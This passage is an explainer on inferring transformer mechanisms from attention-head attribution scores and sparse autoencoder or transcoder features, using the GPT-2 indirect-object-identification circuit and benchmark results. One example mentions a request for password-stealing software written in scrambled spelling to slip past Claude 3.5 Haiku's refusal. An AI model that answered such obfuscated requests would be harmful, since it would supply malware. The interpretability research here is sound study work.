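# Inferring transformer mechanisms from attention-head attribution and auxiliary features

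## Attention heads, features and claims about mechanism

Attention-head attribution methods score each attention head in a transformer language model for its part in some behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. An attention head reads from selected earlier positions in the text and writes a transformed copy of what it finds. The score doesn't show what information the head carries, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the computations inside neural networks, often train a separate model to break the network's internal activity into interpretable pieces called features. They then use those features to describe what the high-scoring heads read and write. How much the two methods establish together depends on how a head works and on the exact claim being made.

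### Inside a head

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its results back. With heads *h* and an MLP (a block of neurons that works on each position separately), a layer changes the vector at position *i* to

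$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \sum_h h(x)_i + m_i$$

where $h(x)_i$ is the output of head *h* and $m_i$ the output of the MLP. The final vector is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that heads and MLPs wrote at that position, and a researcher can ask for one head's share of it. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into logits, one score for every possible next token. Layer normalisation spoils the neatness a little. It rescales the whole vector before each read, so the size of one head's share depends on what the others wrote.

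To decide where to read, a head compares the vector at the current position *i* (the query side) with the vector at each position *j* up to and including it (the key side). The comparison gives an attention score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key weights, which together form its QK circuit, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the size of the head's internal vectors, often 64 or 128. The score is linear in each of the two vectors, so if both are sums of parts, the score is a sum over pairs of parts, one from each vector.

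A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Because this total is fixed, one position can get more attention only if others get less. If two positions have equal scores, each gets half of the attention, and raising one score by 1 gives that position about 73%. A head can therefore attend mostly to "Mary" because something raised the score of "Mary" or because something lowered the score of "John".

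What the head writes depends on its value and output weights, $W_V$ and $W_O$, which form the OV circuit:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The query and key weights enter this formula only through $A_{ij}$. To illustrate this separation, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model with attention layers and no MLPs twice, first to record every attention pattern and then with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. That function takes the recorded patterns as given, so it does not explain why the heads attended where they did.

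The split is clean for a single head. In a deeper model, however, the vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ already contain the output of earlier heads, which can change a later head's queries, keys or values. For example, on text of the form A B … A, an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises the logit of B. It finds B because an earlier head, which attends to the previous token, has written information about A at B's position, and the induction head's key weights pick up that information. An analyst who looked only at the induction head's attention pattern would see that it attends to B but miss the earlier head's role.

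### Features and the error they leave

A feature is a direction in activation space that represents an interpretable property of the input or output, such as "the current token is a first name". Single neurons rarely correspond to such properties. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for the directions by learning to rebuild activations from a few pieces at a time. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction and adds up the results. For an activation *x* this gives

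$$x = b + \sum_f a_f v_f + \varepsilon$$

where $a_f$ is the strength of feature *f* on this input, $v_f$ its direction, $b$ a constant and $\varepsilon$ the error term, the part that the features fail to rebuild. Training makes the error small while it penalises the use of many features at once.

A transcoder has the same sparse form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing the activations it reads. It can therefore replace a step of the model's computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a cross-layer version, whose features each take their input from a single layer's residual stream but help to rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained dictionaries of up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. When they replaced the MLPs in a smaller 18-layer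 model with their largest transcoder, its most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing error back in as a constant and hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed. The resulting model reproduces the original's outputs exactly by construction, and they point out that this match does not guarantee a shared mechanism. The error also has no traceable inputs. In one of their examples, a user asks for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. Almost everything active on the scrambled tokens fell into the error term, so they could not trace the origin of the refusal features.

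### The running example: indirect object identification

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out in unusual detail how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, does one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). Later work on head attribution often returns to this case. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object (IO), and not "John", the subject (S). The subject occurs twice, at positions S1 and S2, and the model makes its prediction at the last token, END.

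The main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. On a prompt with that difference, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time but gave it a mean probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on IOI. The 99.3% and 79.7% figures may well use different scoring rules, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" but rank a third word, such as "the", above both, and the logit difference does not measure that.

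To find out which parts of the model carry the answer, Wang and colleagues averaged head outputs over contrast prompts that don't indicate an answer. These prompts keep the sentence template but use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Beth gave a drink to", so no name occurs twice. Averaging over ordinary indirect object identification (IOI) prompts would have removed less information, because all of those prompts contain a repeated name and the average would retain that repetition.

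The circuit they propose has 26 heads in seven groups. In the usual notation 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role on IOI prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the subject to the token after S1 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | Attend from S2 back to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | Give the same signal by attending from S2 to the token after S1 |
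| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal from S2 to END, where it steers the name movers away from the subject |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from END to the indirect object and copy that name to the output |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when an experimenter disables the name movers |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do and lower the logit of the name they find |

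Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurrier attention patterns than the rest of their groups. Wang and colleagues' account also covers only attention, although disabling all the MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task.

### Four claims about one head

The IOI experiments show that replacing the direct contribution of head 9.9 with its value on a contrast prompt causes a large drop in the logit difference. This is good evidence that head 9.9 matters on these prompts. Papers often slide from a finding like this into three further claims, about what the head writes, why it attends where it does, and what algorithm the whole model follows.

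The drop would look the same whether head 9.9 pushed "Mary" up or pushed "John" down. The replacement also let the head's output pass through later MLPs, so the head might have written something that those MLPs turned into a name. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the head's OV circuit separately to find out what it writes. They took the residual stream at a name token after the first MLP, applied the head's OV weights and the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the top five logits. It was in more than 95% of cases for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is strong evidence of copying, and it comes from the heads' weights rather than their importance scores.

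A head that copies names could copy either name, and the OV test doesn't show which one it will copy. To investigate the choice, Wang and colleagues studied the queries of the name movers. When they replaced the S-inhibition heads' contribution to those queries, attention moved back towards the first "John". The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and position had the larger effect. This explains the attention of head 9.9 in terms of four earlier heads, but Wang and colleagues list the attention patterns of those four heads among the things they do not explain.

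An account of what an attention head writes can fail to explain why the head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and trace the prediction "Sally" with attention patterns held fixed. The trace leads from the earlier "Sally" straight to the output. It omits that "Aunt" preceded "Sally" the first time, which is why the model attends there. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head in the same model that links rhymes by attending from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its OV circuit does ordinary copying, turning a line-break feature into a "say line break" feature. Only its QK circuit, which matches a feature for one "ee" sound at the end of a line with a feature for another, distinguishes it from a head that matches identical tokens. *Decomposing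 Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) still starts from the claim that researchers lack tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token.

The strongest claim is about the algorithm. For IOI, the proposed algorithm finds the names, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Head 9.9 would be just as important and copy just as well under any other rule that directs attention to the right name on these templates. Wang and colleagues tested the rule by adding a sentence that repeats the indirect object, so that both names occur twice. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of the subject had no such effect. So the model depends on detecting repetition, though Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand what the heads do on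 the altered prompts.

All four claims hold for the prompts used to establish them and may fail on others. For example, researchers knew that an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku tracked the width of a line of text, and Luger and colleagues found that it also joins the halves of split words and of years such as 1776. Similarly, "name mover" describes what head 9.9 does on sentences about giving things to people.

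### Auxiliary features and parallel reinforcing features

From here on, *auxiliary feature* means a feature from a separately trained decomposition, such as an SAE or a transcoder, that a researcher uses alongside head scores to say what a head reads or writes. The term is not standard. It includes the rhyme features above, but not directions that come from the model's own weights, such as the unembedding direction for "Mary", or the components that *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* derives from queries and keys. "Auxiliary" refers to the separate training. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations from a small number of active features, and its training objective doesn't refer to any particular head or task, so a feature can describe a head's input well without being the part of the input that the head responds to.

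A *parallel reinforcing feature* pushes toward the same outcome as a feature already named, but by a separate route. For example, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) writes an attention score as a sum of interactions between query-side and key-side features. It applies this to the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sue". A "Mary" feature at the final token interacts with a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue". Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other at the same two positions. The cross terms between the two pairs are weak. An analyst who found only the first pair could correctly explain why attention goes to "Sue", and the aunt-or-uncle pair would be a parallel reinforcing one.

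The definition requires a separate route. In the IOI circuit, the duplicate-token heads and the S-inhibition heads both favour "Mary", but the first group works largely by feeding the second, so the two form a chain. Separate routes can also combine in different ways. In the "Aunt Mary" case, their contributions add up inside a single attention score. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical, disjoint circuits joined by an OR, where either one is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who found only one of these circuits could show that it reproduces the behaviour on its own, but would have described only half of what the model computes.

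## What each head score measures

Common head scores measure different things, and a score can reveal a second route to an answer only if it includes what the head does on that route. Some scores come from one ordinary run of the model. For others, an experimenter changes the head's output and runs the model again, or estimates the result of such a change from gradients. A head can therefore look important on one score and negligible on another even when both are measured correctly.

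For example, suppose a head at the last token of a prompt attends 0.9 to a token S and 0.1 to a token T. (S is only a label here, not the subject of an IOI sentence.) The output of the head's OV circuit, projected onto the logit difference, is 0.1 for S and 5 for T.

### Attention weight

The attention weight $A_{ij}$ measures where the head read from on this prompt. By this measure, S matters nine times as much as T. But each token's contribution to the output is its weight times its projected value, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for S and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for T. T therefore contributes more than five times as much as S, despite receiving less attention.

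Real models produce an extreme version of this at the first position of the text, which often receives a lot of attention even though its value adds almost nothing to what the head writes. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) present UNPACK, which traces the credit for a prediction backwards through a model. When they divided a head's credit among positions by attention weight alone, the first position ranked as most important on 32% of 50 IOI prompts. It never ranked as most important once they also took account of what the head wrote from each position.

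Researchers argued over this gap before most current head scores existed. Early studies of transformers found heads with tidy patterns, such as linking a verb to its direct object, and many readers took these patterns as explanations of the model's decisions. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe two 2019 studies that challenged this reading. Jain and Wallace reported that very different attention distributions could produce identical predictions, so an observed pattern may not be the only one that would give the same output. (In the example, if S and T had the same projected value, the head would contribute the same amount however it divided its attention between them.) Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended tokens often changed little, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes caused large failures.

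Wiegreffe and Pinter replied, also in 2019. On Kadem and Zheng's reading, they separated two properties that the argument had conflated: whether an explanation makes sense to people and whether it matches how the model reached its answer. An attention map can have the first property without the second. Attention maps therefore remained useful as a source of hypotheses, but testing those hypotheses required interventions. By then, Michel and colleagues had removed each of the 144 heads in BERT, an early transformer, in turn and found that most contributed little to performance.

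*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that two heads with equally concentrated attention can have very different effects when disabled. TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that predicts a missing value in a table from labelled example rows, and each of its layers has three heads that attend across the columns. The researchers disabled these heads one at a time on a task where the target was *a* × *b* + *c*. In the first layer, Heads 0 and 2 both had a normalised entropy of 0.22, where 0 means that all attention goes to one place and 1 means an even spread. Disabling Head 2 had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the next largest effect at any layer, while disabling Head 0 had almost none. The first layer showed the same contrast on a second synthetic dataset.

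This is good evidence against inferring importance from concentrated attention, though it comes from two artificial tasks. It doesn't explain why the two heads differ. Entropy measures how narrowly a head attends but not which columns it attends to, so the heads may have read different columns or written different things.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution multiplies attention by content. It takes everything the head wrote at the last token and projects it onto the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one:

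$$\text{DLA}(h) = h(x)_{\text{END}} \cdot d, \qquad d = \frac{w_{\text{LN}}}{\sigma} \odot \left(W_U[\text{right}] - W_U[\text{wrong}]\right)$$

Here $W_U[t]$ is the unembedding vector for token *t*, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation by which the last layer normalisation divides the final vector, $w_{\text{LN}}$ holds that normalisation's learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In the example, the head's score is 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.59.

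The score measures how much the head added directly to the logit difference on this run. Computing it requires one forward pass and no contrast prompt. The residual stream is a sum, so the scores of all heads and MLPs, plus the score of the token's starting vector, add up to the whole logit difference, apart from constant bias terms.

That sum holds only if $\sigma$ keeps its value from this run. Removing the head would change the final vector and $\sigma$, but Chen and colleagues treat $\sigma$ as a constant. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) leave the scale out of $d$ and note that one head's attribution, or the sum of several, need not equal the effect of an intervention.

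A larger gap is that direct attribution omits a head's effects through later components. The duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit act at S2, not at END, so their output there has zero direct logit attribution by construction, even though the proposed algorithm depends on it. S-inhibition heads do write at END, but they work mainly by changing the name movers' queries, which the score also omits. An analyst who ranked heads by direct attribution alone would find the name movers and miss most of the circuit upstream of them.

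The score also includes what a head writes on every prompt, so we can't tell from the 0.59 whether the head responds to this sentence or adds about the same amount to any sentence.

### Ablation

Ablation tests a head by replacing its output with some reference value *r* and running the rest of the model again. With *L* for the logit difference,

$$E_r(h) = L(x) - L(x;\, h \leftarrow r)$$

where $h \leftarrow r$ marks the replacement. Zero ablation sets *r* to zero, mean ablation sets it to the head's average output over some set of prompts, and resample ablation uses the head's output on another prompt.

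Suppose that the head in the example writes 0.50 on average and 0.55 on the contrast prompt. If everything else stays fixed, the three ablations give these effects:

| Replacement | Direct effect | What the number compares |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.59 − 0 = 0.59 | The head's output with no output at all |
| Mean | 0.59 − 0.50 = 0.09 | This prompt with a typical prompt |
| Resample | 0.59 − 0.55 = 0.04 | This prompt with the contrast prompt |

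All three numbers are correct because each measures the head's effect against a different replacement. Most of this head's output is a constant push towards the answer, and very little of it depends on the features that distinguish the two prompts. If a paper doesn't name the replacement, "the head's effect" could mean any figure from 0.04 to 0.59.

Zero ablation can exaggerate a head's role. The head may never output zero in normal use, so later layers receive a vector unlike anything in training, and some of the damage can come from this unfamiliar input instead of from lost information. Mean ablation reduces the problem, but the average depends on the prompts used to compute it, which is why Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with no repeated name.

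Resample ablation uses only values that the model actually produces, but the contrast prompt then largely defines the task, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*. If the contrast for an IOI sentence swaps one name for a random one, the experiment measures how the model prefers the indirect object to a random name, not how it finds the indirect object. A head whose output is the same on both prompts scores zero even if the model needs it for the task.

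The scores in the table are direct effects. Ablating a head also changes what later layers compute, so the measured effect combines the head's direct effect with those downstream changes. A head that acts through other heads can therefore have a large ablation effect even if its direct attribution is near zero. Ablation can also have little effect on the output despite a large direct attribution, because later components can compensate for the missing head.

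### Noising and denoising

When a contrast prompt *x'* closely matches the clean prompt *x*, an experimenter can patch a head's output from either prompt into a run on the other. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces the head's output with its value from the contrast prompt, so it is a resample ablation with a matched prompt. Denoising patches the head's clean value into a run on the contrast prompt.

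$$\text{noising} = L(x) - L(x;\, h \leftarrow h(x'))$$

$$\text{denoising} = L(x';\, h \leftarrow h(x)) - L(x')$$

Noising tests whether the behaviour suffers when one head loses its clean value, and denoising tests whether restoring only that head's clean value brings some of the behaviour back. Researchers often divide the denoising effect by the gap $L(x) - L(x')$, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. In the example, the direct effect is 0.04 under both tests. The two tests give different results when a head's effect depends on what other heads are doing.

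Ablation and denoising gave different results in TabPFN. Gupta and colleagues shifted some of the input columns to make a corrupted run, then restored the clean activations of one head at a time. On the multiplication task, the three heads had similar peak denoising scores of 0.228, 0.196 and 0.228 standard deviations, although ablation had singled out Head 2. Head 2's effect peaked in layer 0 under ablation and in layer 6 under denoising. On the second task, restoring clean values for Heads 1 and 2 in late layers moved the output further from the clean result, by up to 25.5% of the gap. A clean activation in an otherwise corrupted run is an unusual state, so a negative recovery does not necessarily mean that the head works against the answer in normal use.

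Recovery figures can also be high for trivial reasons. Restoring the full residual stream after a layer recovers the output however the model organises the computation, because the later layers have nothing else to read from. Gupta and colleagues recovered about 100% of the output this way at every depth, but this doesn't support their interpretation of the result as a sign of a distributed representation.

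### Path patching

Path patching changes only what one component receives from another, whereas ablating or patching a head changes everything downstream of it. To test whether head *h* matters to receiver *v*, the experimenter subtracts $h(x)$ from the input to *v*, adds $h(x')$ in its place, recomputes *v*, and lets the new output of *v* propagate to the logits. Every other component that takes input from *h* still receives the clean value $h(x)$. If *v* is an attention head, the experimenter can make the swap in its query, key or value input alone.

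This let Wang and colleagues connect the S-inhibition heads to the queries of the name movers, rather than only show that both groups matter. The path from a head straight to the logits gives the direct effect again, which is 0.04 in the example.

Path patching is narrower than head ablation because it tests one connection at a time, so covering a whole model takes many runs. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one can feed the other. Testing the query, key and value inputs separately takes 28,512 patched runs for a single pair of prompts, before counting any MLPs. Because the other connections stay clean in each run, a connection can also look less important than it is if a second route carries the same information.

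### Gradient approximations

Attribution patching replaces these separate runs with an estimate. Let *a* be any activation in the model, $\delta$ the change in it between two prompts, and *M* the output measure, for example the logit difference. The exact effect of the patch and its estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ is the rate at which *M* changes for small changes in the activation, and the estimate assumes that this rate holds all the way to the other prompt's value. One backward pass computes the gradient for every component. According to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total, whereas each exact intervention takes one forward pass.

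The assumption fails badly when a softmax is saturated, meaning nearly all the attention is on one position. Suppose another contrast prompt raises the attention score of T in the example by 4.39, enough to swap the two weights. The head's contribution rises from 0.59 to 4.51, an increase of 3.92. The slope at the starting point is 0.1 × 0.9 × (5 − 0.1) = 0.441, so the linear estimate is 0.441 × 4.39 = 1.94, about half of the true change. If the weights had started at 0.999 and 0.001, a full swap would add 4.89, but the linear estimate would be 0.07. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once its score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001.

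AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) fixes two such failures. For changes to queries and keys, it recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after, which gives the correct 3.92 in the example. The other failure is cancellation, where a positive and a negative effect on different routes sum to almost nothing. AtP* repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, and averages the absolute values of the results, so a component with two opposed effects no longer scores near zero.

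Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from further downstream. They split it into a term for the curvature of the whole remaining network along the patch and a smaller remainder:

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *M*. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two barely correlated (0.04). Correcting the estimate with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. That comparison used MLP neurons, however, so it doesn't settle how much of the error for attention scores comes from the softmax that AtP* recomputes.

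The curvature term takes about as much compute as three backward passes. Zhang and Wang divide it by the first estimate to get a reliability score, $\tilde{R} = |\delta^\top H \delta| / (2|\hat{\Delta}|)$. When the score approaches 1, the estimate may be wrong in size or even sign. They also add the term to the estimate as a correction. In the example, $\tilde{R}$ is 1.76, well above that level, and the corrected estimate is 5.34, which overshoots 3.92. Zhang and Wang expect this for large changes, so they divide the patch into smaller steps. With five steps, their method cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

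Integrated gradients deal with a changing slope by averaging it at several points between the two prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is attribution patching for the connection from a component *u* to a component *v*, and EAP-IG adds the averaging:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{u \to v} = \left(h_u(x') - h_u(x)\right) \cdot \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{k=1}^{Z} \nabla_v L\left(e + \tfrac{k}{Z}(e' - e)\right)$$

Here *e* and *e'* are the token embeddings of the clean and contrast prompts, $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of *v*, and *Z* is the number of steps, often five. With one step, the formula uses the gradient at the contrast prompt, whereas plain EAP uses the gradient at the clean prompt, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes. The choice of starting point alone can therefore change a score.

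Averaging the slope over many small steps in T's attention score would recover the full 3.92. EAP-IG in the form above does not guarantee this for a single component, because it moves the whole input, which changes every other component along the way. A variant, EAP-IG-activations, moves the activations instead, and the compute it needs grows with both the number of layers and the number of steps.

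### How well cheap scores match exact interventions

For single heads, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) gives the most direct comparison of attribution patching with exact patching, using the same trials in Llama-3.1-70B. Effect sizes from the two methods correlated at 0.983, and their lists of the top 20, 50 and 150 heads overlapped by 90% to 95%. The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.60, plausibly because most heads have effects near zero, where a tiny error reorders them. Attribution patching was therefore good enough to shortlist heads in this model, but its full ranking was unreliable.

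Attribution patching estimates may match the exact effects in one model but not in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tests two models that control robots from images and text, and compares effects by layer instead of by head. In GR00T N1.7, the estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the exact effects. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted a large positive effect for changes to direction words, but the exact effect was negative.

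The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues covers more methods but asks a different question. It doesn't check whether each cheap score equals the exact effect. It uses each method's scores to choose a circuit, replaces everything outside the circuit with values from a contrast prompt, and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

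where *m* is the logit difference for the circuit *C*, the full model *N*, or a model with every component replaced ($\emptyset$). A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. Mueller and colleagues compute *f* for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and report the average distance from 1. These are their results for IOI, where lower is better:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
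|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |

Whole components score poorly partly because the rules count all of a head's outgoing connections against any circuit that includes it. More surprisingly, the last row shows that exact patching was best on GPT-2 small but far worse than its own approximations on Qwen. It also did badly on a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. There it scored 0.28 at separating true connections from false ones, compared with 0.44 for random scores and 0.81 for the best gradient method. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it takes more compute, which may partly explain these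 results. They also point out a limit that more examples would not remove, which is that exact patching measures each connection with all the others intact, while a circuit test removes many at once.

Later entries improved the results unevenly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new methods from three teams. Combining four scoring methods raised the area under the curve of *f* for IOI on GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 with EAP-IG. That measure is higher for circuits that do the task well, even better than the full model. The distance from the full model stayed at 0.03. Nikankin and colleagues found that some connections' scores changed sign between samples of the same task, and they discarded those connections. Their distances were among the lowest on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama their distance was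 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which extends the benchmark, finds that MLPs account for most of the disagreement between its rankings and those of older methods. Studies that compare methods on heads alone may therefore find closer agreement than studies of whole circuits.

UNPACK scores how strongly a component affects a later head's attention, without using gradients or interventions. Chen and colleagues freeze the attention weights and MLP activations of one run, which turns the model into a graph of additive contributions. They take the component's contribution to the head's attention score at each position and compute the standard deviation across positions. They use the standard deviation because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. They then removed components from the input of all later attention layers, or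 of all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text.

In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between score and damage within a layer was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. These correlations are high, but Chen and colleagues tested only about five components per layer and chose them to cover the range of scores, and components whose scores are far apart are easier to rank than the full set.

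On IOI, UNPACK recovered the connections that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching. The S-inhibition heads ranked first among the inputs to the name movers' queries once Chen and colleagues left out the first layer, whose heads received high credit on any prompt. Duplicate-token heads 3.0 and 0.1 both feed the S-inhibition heads, but on control prompts in which no name repeats, the share of credit for 3.0 fell from 4.4% to 0.2%, while the share for 0.1 rose from 10.8% to 14.7%. Chen and colleagues needed a control prompt to separate credit that depends on the task from credit that is always there, and they had no suitable control for a second task they tried.

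Li and colleagues' October 2026 study of evidence effects tests direct attribution against two interventions on sets of heads. Their prompts for Pythia-410M contain 200 symbols, some B and some C, followed by a request for one of two words. Changing the number of Bs shifts the model's preference between the words, and the study examines which heads contribute to that shift. For 500 sets of heads in each of four symbol orders, they added up the heads' direct attributions. They then set the same heads' outputs to zero (ablation) or replaced them with averages from prompts with the other number of Bs (patching). The summed attributions correlated at 0.841 to 0.923 with the effect of ablation and at 0.755 to 0.884 with the effect of patching.

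Li and colleagues say that these correlations do not bound the error for any particular set. They prove that the summed attribution is close to both effects if later layers and normalisation react only slightly. The additive form of the residual stream does not guarantee this, so it has to be checked in each case. They also patched attention patterns and written content separately for selected heads. In three of the four orders, the content alone reproduced most of the effect, scoring 0.85 to 0.92 (1 is a perfect match), while the patterns alone scored 0.12 to 0.35. In the fourth order, where all the Cs came first, the patterns scored slightly higher than the content, 0.72 against 0.61.

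Li and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing heads. They picked sets of equal size by direct attribution, by exact patching of single heads, and by a joint search that tested each new head together with those already chosen. They scored each set on how much of the effect it removed and restored, with a maximum of 2. Exact patching scored lowest in every order. When all the Cs came first, for example, it scored 1.285, compared with 1.352 for direct attribution and 1.414 for the joint search. Li and colleagues ranked heads by patching in one direction only but tested the sets in both, which put exact patching at a disadvantage. Even so, measuring each head accurately by itself did not produce the best set.

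## Effects that depend on other heads

A head's measured effect can change with the state of the rest of the model, which is one reason accurate scores for single heads can fail to pick out the best set of heads. Noising and denoising both patch one head, but the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt in noising and on the contrast prompt in denoising. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact relation between the two results and measures it for every attention head in GPT-2 small.

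### The interaction effect

The terms used here come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides the total effect of a cause among the routes by which it acts. The cause here is the switch from the contrast prompt to the clean one. One route runs through the head under study, and the routes around it make up its bypass. A transformer head always has a bypass, because the residual stream carries earlier components' output past it and the other heads in its layer write to the same stream.

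Denoising measures what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect (PIE), and noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE). The interaction effect (INT) is the noising result minus the denoising result, so it uses all four runs:

$$\text{INT} = L(x) - L(x';\, h \leftarrow h(x)) - L(x;\, h \leftarrow h(x')) + L(x')$$

Therefore, NIE = PIE + INT. PIE is the head's effect while its bypass carries information from the contrast prompt, and INT is how much that effect changes when the bypass carries clean information instead. INT is positive if the head has a larger effect in the clean context and negative if it has a smaller one, for example because other components already supply the same answer.

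The total effect of switching prompts is PIE + INT + PDE, where PDE, the pure direct effect, comes from switching the bypass alone. Neither route produces the interaction (INT) by itself, but a noising experiment counts all of it as part of the head's effect. Judea Pearl, who proposed the natural indirect effect (NIE) in 2001, defined it as the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE, so a paper that follows his usage may report a denoising result as the NIE.

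The size of the interaction depends on how far the switch of prompt moves the head's output ($\delta_h$), how far it moves the bypass ($\delta_B$), and how curved the rest of the network is:

$$\text{INT} = \delta_h^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference, averaged over the region between the four runs. The formula multiplies it by the head's change on one side and the bypass's change on the other. Curvature also causes most of the error in attribution patching, but there the patch multiplies the matrix on both sides.

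INT is therefore zero if either the head or the bypass writes the same thing on both prompts. It is also zero if the two changes add up downstream, as in a linear network. Real transformers have softmaxes, normalisation and nonlinear neurons after almost every head, so the changes need not add up. However, INT was negligible in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from hand-written programs. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved six IOI heads from their clean values to their contrast values, INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

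### Two heads joined by OR, AND or an average

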